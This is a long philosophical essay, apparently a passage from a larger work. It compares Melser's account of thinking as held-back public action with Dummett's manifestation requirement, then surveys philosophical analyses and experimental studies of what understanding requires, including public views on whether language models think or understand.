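Melser builds thinking out of two abilities. One is acting in concert with someone else, as when a baby smiles because her mother is smiling. The other is performing an action only in token form, by beginning it and stopping short, as when someone starts to raise an arm but ends by scratching a cheek. In his thesis, Melser used the word "incepting" for something very similar, in which a person gets ready to act and stays ready but keeps herself from visibly starting. She may do this for show, like a mother who draws back her arm as if to throw a snowball. In thinking, the performance is usually too slight for anyone else to notice. Children begin to learn it in infancy with the help of adults, and after years of practice it becomes second nature. The activity they hold back is always social, and most often it is conversation.

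We can apply the theory to a child learning to count. A father and his three-year-old climb the stairs, saying "one, two, three" together, one number per step. At first she joins in only where she can, and he notices when she skips "four". Later he stops after "two" and she carries on, doing alone what they used to do together. A few months later, she counts her coat buttons in a whisper, pointing at each. Over time she stops whispering and just moves her lips, then just nods. Eventually she can look at the buttons, keeping still and silent, before saying "five".

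On Melser's view, the girl is still doing what she did on the stairs, except that she now begins each number and holds it back. No inner process has replaced the public one. This also lets Melser answer Ryle's long-standing question about what Rodin's *Le Penseur* is doing. The thinker is going through, in token form, things that he could do openly and once did openly with others.

The answer is attractive for counting and for silent conversation, but it doesn't explain what makes a girl's silent count "five" rather than "six", since she is equally silent whichever word she stops herself from saying. Presumably she is ready to say "five", and would say it if she stopped holding back. But this readiness is a lasting condition of the girl, and it must depend on something in her brain that differs according to the number she has reached. A cognitive scientist could reasonably say that this is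 the inner state he has been trying to study.

### From teaching to public action

Hocutt uses his own example to explain why Melser thinks learning to think must begin in public. A baby learns to feel disgust at its own faeces by copying its mother, who grimaces, calls them dirty and keeps away from them. She can encourage the right reaction only if she can see how the baby reacts. The child later learns to suppress the grimace and show its disgust in words alone, and eventually to feel it without any outward sign.

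We can set out the argument as follows.

1. People learn to think, and they learn it from others.
2. Others can teach someone an activity only if they can observe that person doing it.
3. Therefore, when people first learn to think, their thinking is observable.
4. An activity remains, in essence, what it was when people first learned it.
5. Therefore thinking is in essence an observable activity, even when an adult does it in silence.

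People who have learned something cannot always show it. Melser tries to link learning to showing by claiming that teachers must be able to observe what they teach. If the argument works, anyone who can think must have learned to think, and must have shown their thinking to somebody while learning.

The claim about teachers is too strong. A teacher drilling a class in mental arithmetic asks for seven times eight, hears "fifty-four", and says no. She observes the answer and not the calculation, yet her pupils get better at calculating. Teaching requires something observable, but the result of the activity may be enough. Melser can reply that these pupils first learned to multiply aloud or on paper. They probably did, but that is a fact about how children usually learn and doesn't follow from what teaching is.

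The father on the stairs faces the same difficulty. He can hear his daughter whisper and see her nod, but when she first counts silently, he hears only the word "five". If teachers could teach only what they observe, nobody could teach this final step, which adult thinking depends on. Melser might say that adults teach children how to abbreviate, and that children carry the abbreviation further by themselves. That seems right, but it means that others help people learn to think without teaching them the whole skill.

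Melser also counts being unobservable to others among the marks of thinking. This is consistent with the conclusion if thinking is observable when children learn it and becomes unobservable later. But the conclusion can then mean only that an adult's thought belongs to a kind of activity that people sometimes carry out in the open, not that anyone could observe that particular thought.

### Innate abilities and the importance of origins

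Wilson first objects that Melser makes his theory true by definition. To copy a smile, a baby must perceive it, move its own face, coordinate the two, and recognise when it has succeeded. Melser acknowledges that people would normally regard these abilities as aspects of thinking, which would mean that babies think before they do anything in concert. He replies that the abilities are not really cognitive and are more like reflexes. Wilson calls this victory by "semantic fiat". The objection is hard to answer because Melser himself counts perceiving as thinking. He needs a reason independent of his theory for saying that an adult who sees a smile is performing a learned action while a baby who sees one is having a reflex.

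Wilson also points to research that Melser ignores. Since Susan Carey's *Conceptual Change in Childhood* appeared in 1985, many developmental psychologists have argued that children have innate conceptual structures for dealing with physical objects, numbers and other minds, and some of their evidence comes from infants only a few months old. If they are right, some thinking doesn't have to be learned, and the argument's first premise is false. Melser can't reply that these abilities must be physiological because they are innate, since the dispute is about whether something innate can be cognitive.

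Wilson has another argument from innate structure, which is less damaging. Even if all thinking grows out of joint activity, something must enable babies to take part in it, and Wilson expects the explanation to involve structures inside them. Melser could accept this, because needing certain structures for an action doesn't make it something those structures do. Nobody could swim without lungs, for example, but swimming is still an action of the swimmer.

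Hocutt, who admires the book, would like Melser to make this concession. He thinks Melser is too quick to conclude that, because people learn to think, thinking presupposes nothing innate. He points out that behaviourists such as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine accepted innate equipment without giving up behaviourism. He also thinks Melser overstates his case against studying the brain, because people could hardly think without brains that work in some ways like a computer. These amendments would make the theory more believable, but they would not answer the developmental psychologists, who say that babies are born with some knowledge or concepts, not merely the means of learning to think.

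The premise about origins is the weakest part of the argument. Wilson identifies it as a central assumption of the book and notes that one could reject it by separating how people acquire something from what justifies it. He sides with Melser but would like the principle to be stated and defended more carefully. It does need a better defence, because many children learn to swim while a parent holds them up, yet swimming isn't essentially something one does while being held. Melser could limit the principle to cases where the later activity is an abbreviated form of the earlier one, but then he would have to assume what he set out to prove, that silent thinking is an abbreviated form of public activity.

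### What Melser's theory would mean for machines

Melser's theory has implications for machines, but these are inferred from what he says about people. Hocutt reports that Melser believes only humans learn to think, which Hocutt doubts. The theory itself supports this restriction less than one might expect.

On this theory, the operations inside a computer are not thinking, because they are processes and not actions. But Melser says the same about the operations inside a brain, so he can't deny that a machine thinks just because it has only machinery inside it. The question would be whether the whole system acts, in the sense in which a woman eats and her stomach does not.

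Melser gives us little help in deciding whether machines can act. He treats action as too basic to define, and holds that people understand one another's actions through empathy, by imagining themselves in the other person's situation. Empathy is a poor test for machines, because people also feel it for cartoon characters. He also argues that actions have purposes and mechanical processes do not. Hocutt replies that Melser overlooks the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain purposive behaviour mechanically, by how its consequences modify it. Engineers use much the same principle when they train a program by rewarding some of its outputs. If Skinner's explanation is adequate for people, the mechanical origin of a program's behaviour doesn't show that the program has no purposes.

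Even if a machine does act, the theory would still require it to have the right history to count as thinking. A pocket calculator would not qualify, because it never did a sum together with anyone. A robot that learned to count with an engineer on the stairs, then alone, then in a whisper, and finally in silence would apparently have everything the theory mentions except a human body. Whether a language model has a similar history depends on how it was trained. A machine without such a history would not be thinking, however good its proofs or its conversation. That is a strong conclusion to rest on the principle that origins reveal essences. Someone who doubts that principle may still be interested in how a machine acquired its abilities, but the theory gives them no reason to think that the wrong history rules out thought.

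### Dummett's target

Dummett did not include history in his requirement. He began from Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), he compares a statement to a chess piece. A bishop's powers are only what the rules allow it to do, and a player who believed that bishops also had some secret power would not know any more about chess. Dummett held that no part of a statement's meaning could lie "solely in the mind of the individual who apprehends that meaning". In his view, two people who agree completely about how to use a statement mean the same thing by it.

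Dummett wanted to use this idea against a view of truth he called realism. Take the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock." Nobody recorded whether he did, and presumably nobody will ever find out. Realists say the sentence is still either true or false. Many add that understanding a sentence means knowing its truth conditions, or what would have to be the case for it to be true. Understanding the sentence about Socrates would then mean knowing a condition that may have been met, though no one can now detect whether it was. Dummett gave two arguments that nobody could have this kind of knowledge.

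The acquisition argument concerns how people learn a language.

1. Children learn what sentences mean from the way people around them use those sentences, in situations that both they and their teachers can recognise.
2. If realism is right, the meaning of some sentences depends on conditions that can hold without anyone being able to recognise them.
3. No teacher could show a child that such a condition held, so no child could learn to connect a sentence with it.
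4. Children do learn the meanings of these sentences. Their meanings therefore do not depend on such conditions.

The manifestation argument concerns what speakers can do once they have learned.

1. A speaker must be able to show, in using a sentence, everything that her understanding of it consists in.
2. If realism is right, understanding some sentences consists in knowing conditions that can hold undetectably.
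3. Nothing a speaker does with such a sentence could show that she knows this kind of condition. Her use shows only that she knows what would count as evidence for the sentence or against it.
4. Understanding a sentence therefore does not consist in knowing this kind of condition.

The manifestation argument starts from the manifestation requirement, which holds that understanding must be demonstrable. Dummett used this requirement to argue for his view of truth; he didn't infer it from that view. One can therefore accept the requirement and still think he was wrong about Socrates.

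According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett*, he proposed that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. He hoped to conclude that nothing can be true unless evidence for it is possible, and that some familiar logic is therefore unsafe. One of Dummett's examples is a man named Jones, now dead, who never faced danger in his life. Suppose we could prove that Jones would have joined the navy if he was brave, and also if he was not. Classical logic allows us to conclude that he would have joined. On Dummett's view, we would first have to establish whether he was brave, which we cannot do.

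Dummett thought this reasoning had to be tried separately on mathematics, the past, the physical world and other subjects, and he did not claim that it succeeds for all of them. His view of truth also does not automatically lead to a new logic. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, separates the claim that every statement is either true or false from the claim that a statement can be true even if no one could detect it. A person might accept that truths can escape detection and still deny that "He is bald" is always true or false, because baldness is vague. Wright takes undetectable truth to be the main doctrine of realism because Dummett's arguments are aimed most directly at it.

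### Why the possibility of display comes first

Dummett offered the acquisition argument as independent support for his conclusion. Slade's *Anti-Realism* (1982) defends Dummett's general position but denies that the acquisition argument supports it independently, and holds that the manifestation argument is prior. There are at least two good reasons to agree with Slade.

The acquisition argument assumes that a child has only other people's use of words to go on. Many linguists and philosophers reject this. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor held that children bring a great deal of innate structure to learning a language, so what a child comes to know may go beyond anything the adults around it displayed. Dummett replied that unconscious knowledge of a universal grammar was at best an explanatory hypothesis, whereas he wanted an orderly account of facts that are open to view. This reply is weak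 by itself, because an explanatory hypothesis may be true. It has force only if we already accept that meaning must be open to view, which is the manifestation requirement. That requirement applies even to a child born knowing what every word means, since Dummett can still ask how the child's knowledge would show.

The second reason is that the acquisition argument starts from the fact that human beings learn their languages. At most, it shows what meaning must be like if creatures like us are to learn it. It cannot show that understanding must be learnable by anyone who has it, because it does not cover a creature or machine that never needed to learn.

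Dummett defends the manifestation requirement by appealing to communication. If the meaning of "sneeze" had an ingredient that never affected how anyone used the word, two people could talk about sneezing all their lives, agree about every case, and mean different things without ever discovering it. He thought this absurd, since the whole function of the word is to let people tell each other things. This is a reasonable argument about what the word means in a shared language, but it is less convincing about everything in a particular speaker's understanding. Realists who think of understanding as a mental state say that a word's meaning depends on its role in the speaker's thought. On that view, people can communicate as long as enough of the meaning is public.

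### How much must a speaker be able to show?

*The Manifestation Challenge* (Shahmir and HosseinKhani, 2018) explains how Wright later developed the requirement by distinguishing two sorts of ability. A sentence like "That is salty" poses no difficulty. A speaker who understands it can put the food in her mouth and recognise whether the sentence is true, and Wright treats this ability as the core of her understanding. The surrounding abilities include gathering indirect evidence, drawing inferences from the sentence, and using it to say what other people believe. With the sentence about Socrates, she has many of the surrounding abilities. She can infer that he was asleep at some point in the night, and she knows that a gaoler's diary would be relevant. But she has no ability that corresponds to tasting the food, and Wright challenges the realist to say what could take its place.

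Realists commonly reply that we understand the sentence because we understand its words, such as "Socrates", "sneezed" and "asleep", and know how they combine. We learned each word from cases we could check, and showed that we understood it in such cases too. The philosopher Bob Hale gave a reply of this kind to the acquisition argument. McGlynn (2006) asks why explaining how we could come to understand such a sentence should be enough to answer Dummett. The doubt seems justified, because answering the manifestation argument also requires explaining how speakers would show that they understand the whole sentence as the realist does.

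John McDowell replies that speakers show their knowledge of truth conditions in the ordinary practice of asserting such sentences in suitable circumstances, and that demanding anything more is superfluous. For example, a historian might say, "He had a bad cold that week, so he may well have sneezed, but we'll never know." She distinguishes what happened from what anyone can find out by using the sentence. Likewise, most people accept without hesitation that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, although no one will ever count them. Shahmir and HosseinKhani defend McDowell against Wright's further objections.

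Dummett's supporters answer that such remarks only show how widely people misunderstand truth. They think we learn the notion in cases we can check and then extend it to cases where it doesn't apply. This answer is awkward for anyone who holds that use determines meaning, because if people regularly talk as though a statement can be true without evidence for it, then that is how they use the word "true". Dummett was willing to criticise ordinary practice, and he never sympathised with Wittgenstein's view that philosophy should leave it alone. But he then needs a reason to count some of our use as a guide to meaning and some as a mistake.

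The historian's remark is still only defeasible evidence of what she understands. If she went on to say that Socrates can't have sneezed because nobody knows that he did, we would withdraw our judgement. No one could meet Dummett's demand that understanding be *fully* manifest if that ruled out evidence which later events could overturn. Wittgenstein's pupil followed the rule "+2" correctly up to 1000 and then wrote 1004. If a long run of correct answers is not enough, nobody has ever shown that they understand "+2", which concerns nothing undetectable. Wright observes that our best grounds for almost any statement about the world are defeasible in the same way, and it would be strange to hold statements about what people understand to a higher standard. Peter Pagin has even questioned whether the verification-based kind of meaning that Dummett preferred could be fully manifest.

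People sometimes seem to recognise more than their answers show. Psychologists gave students arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels." The conclusion follows from the premises, but most of the students said that it did not, apparently because it is false. Wim De Neys collected evidence that such students still detect a conflict. They took longer over these arguments than over similar ones with believable conclusions, felt less confident, looked back at the premises and conclusions more, and showed greater arousal in skin measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these results as a difficulty for Dummett, since the students' verdicts did not reveal their grasp of logic. They are a difficulty if "use" covers only what people say, but others can also observe hesitation and lack of confidence, so the experiments are not an example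 of understanding that nobody could detect. They suggest that people can show what they understand without meaning to, in ways that take careful measurement to find.

### Public without being behaviourist

Dummett demands that understanding be open to view, but a person can hold that understanding must show in behaviour without identifying it with behaviour. Sanford Shieh has defended full manifestability on conceptual grounds, without a behaviourist interpretation, and Slade argues that Dummett's position need not be reductive. The demand can still look like behaviourism. Quine said that in linguistics "one has no choice" but to be a behaviourist, while critics including Chomsky have held that if Dummett wants to reduce knowledge of meaning to behaviour, we should reject his requirement.

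Wright's version of the requirement suggests how this might work. He says that a speaker's abilities don't count unless she can also judge whether she and others use an expression correctly. When the girl on the stairs says "three, five", stops, and says "no, four", her father hears her correct a mistake. This describes what she did in public, but it includes much more than the sounds she made and their order. It resembles Ryle's "thick" description of the boy who winks.

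This defence raises a problem, because Dummett also wanted a theory of meaning that explains what understanding is without taking it for granted. If we describe only the girl's sounds, we leave room for doubt about whether she understands numbers, but if we say that she corrected her mistake, we have already credited her with some grasp of counting. The choice of description matters much more for a machine than for a child, whose understanding of some things is not in question. A record of a program's output is a series of marks, and someone who says that the program corrected itself or withdrew an assertion may already be assuming that it understands, which is what the record was supposed to prove.

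### A history of teaching or the possibility of display

Melser and Dummett both oppose the idea that thought is essentially hidden. Melser holds that thinking is made from public joint activity, and Dummett holds that meaning consists in use. But they would disagree about a robot whose engineers built it to count, and to talk about counting, before they first switched it on. On Melser's theory the robot does not think, because it has never done anything together with anyone. Under Dummett's requirement the robot's origins don't matter, but it must be able to count things it has never met before, notice when someone skips a number, and explain why a count of six was wrong.

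Suppose a woman learned to count with her father in the usual way, but her silent counting can no longer affect anything she says or does, even in the most favourable conditions. Melser could still say that she is counting, because she is doing in token form what she once did aloud. On Dummett's approach, there would be nothing left for her understanding of the numbers to consist in. The example is far-fetched, and one may doubt that anything would make her silent performance counting rather than something else. If that doubt is right, Melser's account must require that thinking can be shown, as well as that it was taught.

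"Possibility" has to be interpreted broadly. In lectures published in 2004, Dummett relaxed his own requirement for statements about the past, proposing that such a statement is true if someone suitably placed could have established it. A friend awake in the cell could have heard Socrates sneeze, so on this proposal there may be a fact about whether he did. The same broad interpretation would cover the woman whom the sorcerer keeps from speaking French. But the more obstacles we imagine away, the less the requirement excludes, and at some point we are describing the abilities of a different woman.

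Dummett's requirement is the easier of the two to defend, because it does not depend on the claim that origins reveal essences. It is also easier for a machine to satisfy. But even if speakers must be able to show everything they understand, a convincing display does not guarantee understanding, as the example of Kevin and the Ming vases shows.

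## Which abilities understanding needs, in philosophers' analyses and in surveys

Ryle, Wittgenstein and Dummett all tied understanding to what people can do, but none of them listed the abilities it takes. More recent philosophers have tried to, usually by starting with the narrower case of understanding why something happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates this from understanding a whole subject, such as politics. People can apparently understand a subject fairly well while holding some false beliefs about it. Copernicus thought the Earth's orbit was a circle, but he still understood the planets better than Ptolemy had. Understanding why something happened leaves less room for error. A man who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started doesn't understand why the house burned down, even if he knows a lot about arson.

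### Six abilities and a house fire

In 2016, Alison Hills published an influential list of what it takes to understand why something is so. She holds that someone who understands this has "cognitive control" over the explanation. Morita (2024) quotes her conditions in full in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. If p is the fact and q is the reason for it, the person must believe that p and that q is why p, and must be able to do six things in the right sort of circumstances. Suppose that Anna's house burned down (p) because its wiring was faulty (q). If Anna understands why, she can do the following.

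1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why p. The fire investigator tells her that the insulation on an old cable had crumbled and that the bare wires sparked inside a wooden wall, and she sees what he means.
2. She can explain why p in her own words, for instance to her insurer.
3. She can conclude from q that p, or that p is likely. If she had known about the bare wires, she could have worked out that the house was in danger.
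4. She can draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. When she finds that her brother has run a frayed cable under a rug, she can tell that the rug may catch fire.
5. Given p, she can give the right explanation, q.
6. Given a fact similar to p, she can give the right explanation of that. If her brother's rug does catch fire, she can trace the fire to the cable.

Suppose Anna tells her young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The case comes from Duncan Pritchard, and versions of it appear throughout the debate. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, but he believes his mother, who knows what she is talking about. When a teacher asks him what caused the fire, he answers correctly. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

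The boy can do several of the things on Hills's list. If someone mentions the fire, he can give the right explanation by repeating what his mother said. If someone mentions the faulty wiring, he can say from memory that the house burned down. He may even follow the investigator's explanation, if only in the sense that he takes in each sentence. But he clearly can't put the explanation in his own words or say anything useful about his uncle's rug. In Hills's account, then, it is mainly the similar cases that distinguish the boy from someone who understands why the house burned down, much as the 2.5-second fall distinguished EQUATION from LOOK-UP.

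Hills does not say how similar the cases must be, so we can't tell from the list whether it matters if Anna can deal with frayed cables but is baffled by an overheating laptop. Chen and colleagues mention a more general standard from James Woodward, who thinks talk of "seeing" or "grasping" comes down to being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This ability also comes in degrees, since Anna can answer more of these questions than her son and fewer than an electrician.

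It may be impossible to know a cause without being able to answer at least one such question. In 2019 Hu described a child who pushes a toy car and believes that her push is making it move, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't pushed it. Hu thinks the child doesn't really know that her push moved the car. If Hu is right, then to know why the house burned down, Anna's son must be able to say that it would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. Knowing why would then seem to be a small amount of understanding why.

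Morita replies that the boy can answer this question only because he already has the concept of a cause. The boy could give the same answer about any cause his mother named, so it doesn't show that he has learned anything about wiring. This seems right, and Hu grants that knowing the cause of something isn't enough for a sophisticated understanding of it.

### Someone who can no longer explain

Ruth has been an electrician for thirty years. An illness has left her unable to explain anything in speech, writing, drawings or gestures. She still finds faults in old buildings, repairs them, and refuses to switch on a circuit that would overheat. Does she understand why faulty wiring burned down Anna's house?

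On a strict reading of Hills's list, Ruth does not understand, because she can't give an explanation in her own words. Hills requires success only "in the right sort of circumstances", which would excuse an electrician with a sore throat, but Ruth's loss is permanent. Yet it is hard to believe that Ruth understands house fires no better than Anna's son does. Hills could reply that Ruth does understand, because she still explains things to herself. The requirement would then be the ability to think an explanation through, and telling it to others would only be the usual way of showing that ability.

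Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account accommodates Ruth's case. He proposed that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. He reasoned that understanding a thing is connected with being able to manipulate it, and that because understanding is mental, the manipulation must be mental too. Ruth can picture the circuit in Anna's wall, imagine a thicker cable in place of the old one, and see that it would not have overheated. Anna's son also has a representation of the fire, but he can do hardly anything with it. The account combines the ability-based and model-based approaches, since it requires both an inner representation and the ability to use it. It therefore needs a definition of "useful". If practical results decide the matter, a sufficiently detailed LOOK-UP might seem to qualify along with EQUATION.

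Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, reduces the list to a single ability. He takes understanding why something happens to be grasping a correct explanation of it, and argues that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. For example, a block slides down a frictionless slope because gravity pulls it straight down while the slope pushes on it at right angles to the surface, and the two forces add up to one that points along the slope. A student can learn by rote to draw the slope's push and get every question about slopes right, yet leave such forces out or put them in the wrong places when given a new arrangement of objects. Strevens says that she knows the correct explanation for the block but barely grasps part of it. When the idea later "clicks", she can draw these forces almost anywhere, and on his account this new ability is her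 new grasp.

Strevens measures grasp by how accurately someone recognises instances and how wide a range of them she can recognise. Speed doesn't count in itself, so he says practising long division makes someone faster without improving her grasp of division. It also doesn't matter whether she can use what she recognises. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can check whether 41 is prime, though she can't yet use primes to prove or explain anything. Strevens thinks she firmly grasps what a prime number is, though he accepts that she has a lot more to understand about primes. Ruth likewise keeps her grasp as long as she can tell faulty wiring from sound wiring and recognise how faulty wiring leads to a fire.

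He is generous about what counts as being able to recognise something. He admits that he may not be able to pick out the forgeries in an art gallery, but says he grasps what a forgery is because he would recognise one if he watched the forger paint it. In the gallery, though, he knows what makes a painting a forgery, and someone who thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge could say that this knowledge alone explains his grasp of what a forgery is.

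Khalifa takes roughly that position in *EMU Defended*. He holds that understanding why something is the case involves no abilities beyond the reliable ones needed to know a correct explanation of it. He was answering Mark Newman, who had compared two people. One has learned by rote that an aeroplane can fly because of the difference in air pressure above and below its wings, but has no answer when asked how a hang-glider stays up. The other knows the same explanation and can see how it extends to hang-gliders. Newman says that the second person has know-how as well as knowledge. Khalifa replies that she just has more knowledge, because she also knows why hang-gliders fly and knows in more detail how air pressure keeps a wing up.

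This reply works best once she has thought about hang-gliders. Before anyone asks her, she may have no beliefs about them, and she differs from the first person in being able to work out the answer. Khalifa can point to her more detailed knowledge of wings, but the first person could presumably memorise those details too. He can also fall back on the claim that knowledge itself takes cognitive ability, and that knowing a good explanation of winged flight includes being able to identify what all winged flight has in common. He and Hills then agree that understanding takes abilities, and disagree mainly about whether to count those abilities as part of knowledge.

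On Khalifa's account, Ruth still understands, provided that she still knows the correct explanation and can tell it from incorrect ones. Anna's son is a harder case for him because, on the simplest version of the account, the boy understands why the house burned down just by knowing that faulty wiring explains the fire. Khalifa can say that the boy understands only a little, because he knows almost nothing about how the wiring and the fire are connected.

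Hills and Khalifa both hold that understanding requires beliefs, which makes their accounts hard to apply to machines. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether current AI systems believe anything. They suggest extending such accounts to other representations with similar content, so that a machine could count as understanding even if its internal states aren't beliefs.

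### Whether these abilities are know-how

Hills calls the abilities on her list practical know-how. Emily Sullivan argued in 2018 that this confuses two kinds of ability. Making a vase on a potter's wheel takes practical ability. Forming true beliefs also takes ability, but of a kind that ordinary factual knowledge already needs. A detective knows that his client's wife is having an affair only because he can tell reliable informants from unreliable ones, yet nobody would call his knowledge of the affair know-how. Sullivan goes through Hills's list and finds only abilities like the detective's. Following an explanation, for example, means comprehending sentences, and drawing a conclusion means judging what the evidence supports. On this view, Ruth has presumably lost the practical skill of telling people things but kept the abilities that make up her understanding.

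Sullivan also gives the example of a basement fire started by a box of old 9-volt batteries. She argues that anyone who knows these batteries caused the fire could also conclude that AA batteries would not have. Morita disagrees. If the fire marshal tells the homeowner's young daughter that the 9-volt batteries caused the fire, and she knows he is trustworthy, then she knows what caused it. But nothing he has said tells her whether AA batteries would have been safe, or that tape across the top of the batteries might have prevented the fire.

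In Morita's other example, Alice reads in a reliable textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that its electric charge is unevenly spread, because it is shaped like a three-sided pyramid. She believes this because she has good reason to trust the book, and so she knows it. If she then reads that a water molecule is bent, she may have no idea that water is polar too. She gained her knowledge by using an ability to judge textbooks. If she understood why ammonia is polar, she would have a different ability, to work out from a molecule's shape whether it is polar.

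These examples show that understanding why takes more than knowing the cause. They are weaker evidence against Sullivan's claim about kinds of ability, since working out that water is polar is still a way of forming a true belief and is not much like pottery. Morita allows that the two abilities may be of the same kind. But even if Sullivan is right about this, the ability can be a skill, since chemistry students practise working out polarity from shape and get better at it.

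### What people mean by "knows how"

Philosophers usually rely on their own judgement about cases like these. Surveys can show whether other people use the words in the same way, which matters if the question is what our concept of understanding requires. But they can't show whether a particular person or machine understands anything, just as a poll finding that most people call whales fish wouldn't show that whales are fish.

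One survey arose from the dispute over whether knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson had said that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't do herself. Alva Noë predicted in 2005 that most English speakers would disagree. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024) reports that John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright tested this on 190 people in 2009. Their story was about Pat, who has taught complicated ski stunts for twenty years and is considered the best in the business. He skis well but has never been able to do the stunts. Many of his pupils do them well, and some have won international medals or competed in the Olympics. 81% of the participants said both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he can't do them.

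Noë's prediction about Pat was wrong, but Barker doubts the result shows that people can know how to do something without being able to do it. "Pat knows how to do the stunts" may mean that he knows how *he* could do them, or that he knows how *one* could do them. Barker thinks people agree with the sentence because they hear it the second way. In that sense, someone who has watched a barista may know how one makes an espresso without being able to make one herself.

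The story also leaves out why Pat can't do the stunts. If his skis are broken, he still has the ability, like the tennis player without a racquet. If he has severe arthritis, he knows at most how he could do them if he didn't have it. Barker's reading is plausible, and a survey could test it by asking separately whether Pat knows how he himself could do the stunts.

Bengson and Moffett had already argued against this sort of reading in 2007. They point out that a figure skater who wants to learn a difficult jump has to practise it, but she can't really practise it if she is confused about what it involves. So in their view she must know how to do the jump herself, not only how others do it, before she can do it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a beginner can practise a jump while still finding out how to do it.

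In *Know-how and concept possession*, Bengson and Moffett (2007) observe that it sounds fine to say that Irina, a skater, knows how to do a quintuple salchow (a jump with five turns in the air) but is unable to do one, while it sounds wrong to say that she knows how to add but is unable to. They explain the difference by what it takes to master the two ideas. A person can fully understand what a quintuple salchow is without being physically able to do one, but being able to add is part of having a reasonable command of addition.

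Bengson and Moffett consider a possible exception. Suppose Irina can say what addition is, but a neurological disorder makes her subtract whenever she tries to add, so she answers "two" when asked for seven plus five. They reply that if she sometimes does the sum correctly in her head and only goes wrong in moving from the sum to her answer, then she can add. If she never does it correctly, it is doubtful that she knows how. Either way, the case doesn't separate knowing how to add from being able to. The 81% who thought that Pat could know how without being able to were judging a case about skiing, so we shouldn't expect them to say that someone could know how to do long division without being able to do it.

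In *Evidence for anti-intellectualism about know-how from a sentence recognition task*, the psychologists Harmon and Horne (2016) tested which sentences people recognised instead of asking for their opinions. They took the results to favour the view that know-how is not factual knowledge. The ordinary use of "knows how" therefore gives some support to both sides.

### When people say that someone understands

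The word "understands" has had less attention. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, ran four experiments comparing it with "knows". In one, adults in the United States read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can't answer any further questions about it. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with either "Richard knows why Mercury has some oddities in its observed orbit" or the same sentence with "understands". Agreement was higher for "knows". In a version where Richard had never connected relativity with the orbit, agreement was low for both verbs, with no significant difference.

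Richard's case is like that of Anna's son, except that Richard is an adult, and participants judged it much as Pritchard would. The experiment had 142 participants after the researchers excluded 188 who failed to consent, finish, or answer every question about the story correctly. The later experiments also excluded many people. These exclusions make it more likely that the remaining participants read carefully, but less likely that they represent everyone who took part.

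Another 99 people followed a student called Edward through a week of lessons on the extinction of the dinosaurs. On Monday he knows nothing about the cause. On Tuesday he learns that an asteroid was responsible but can't say how. He then learns that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally, and eventually he can explain the whole mechanism, including why other asteroids did not have the same effect. People rated whether he knew why the dinosaurs died out or whether he understood why, and both ratings rose at every stage, from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Once Edward knew anything about the cause, people agreed more readily that he knew why than that he understood why, but the choice of verb affected the ratings much less than how much he had learned. People seem to use the two words in similar ways but to require somewhat more for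 "understands".

Wilkenfeld and colleagues think the standard is higher because saying that someone understands something marks them out as an expert worth consulting. To test this, they had 65 people read about eight characters who each make an X appear on a computer screen by accident. The characters range from one who knows almost nothing about computers to one who has learned more than anyone else. Participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding, and how good each would be to consult. The researchers then calculated how closely each participant's three sets of ratings rose and fell together, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

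Ratings for knowing and for understanding correlated equally well, at about 0.86, with answers about how to make an X appear. For questions about who could help with a technical computer problem, the correlation was 0.74 for understanding and 0.68 for knowing. The gap was larger in a last experiment with 47 people, which asked about both solving a computer problem and advising someone else how to solve it. There the correlations were 0.72 for understanding and 0.62 for knowing. So when people say that someone understands why one thing happened, they tend to expect that person to cope with related problems. Coping with related problems is close to the abilities on Hills's list that Anna's son lacks. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that the purpose of the word "understand" is to pick out experts.

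The experiments can't show whether Hills or Khalifa is right, because the characters who know more can also explain more. Richard can't answer follow-up questions, but he also lacks the knowledge he would need to answer them. Separating the two accounts would require asking about a person like Ruth, who has the knowledge but can no longer explain it.

### What people say about machines

Researchers have disagreed about whether machines could understand. In 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing. The survey had 480 respondents, and 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Models have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest. The question was also about what was possible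 in principle, so someone could have agreed while thinking that no model at the time understood language.

More recent studies have surveyed the public, asking more about thinking than about understanding. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. On the capacities Stone labels Thinking, they rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but not above human adults. On those labelled Experience, they rated it below everything except robots. Many people therefore seem willing to say that a machine thinks a good deal but feels very little. If they also believed that understanding requires conscious experience, they would presumably hesitate to say that it understands, but we can't infer from ratings of thinking whether they hesitate.

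Surveys about consciousness don't fill this gap. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a study of 1,736 people in Poland, builds on a 2024 finding by Colombatto and Fleming that most American adults attribute at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. The finding is compatible with Stone's low ratings, because "at least some" may be very little, but it doesn't tell us whether the same people think ChatGPT understands what they type.

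The surveys also cover different systems. Stone asked about ChatGPT, whereas Michael and colleagues asked about any model that someone might one day train on text. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a trained model alone, the same model with tools such as internet search, and a model and a human user working as a unit. Someone who says "AI understands medicine" could mean any of these.

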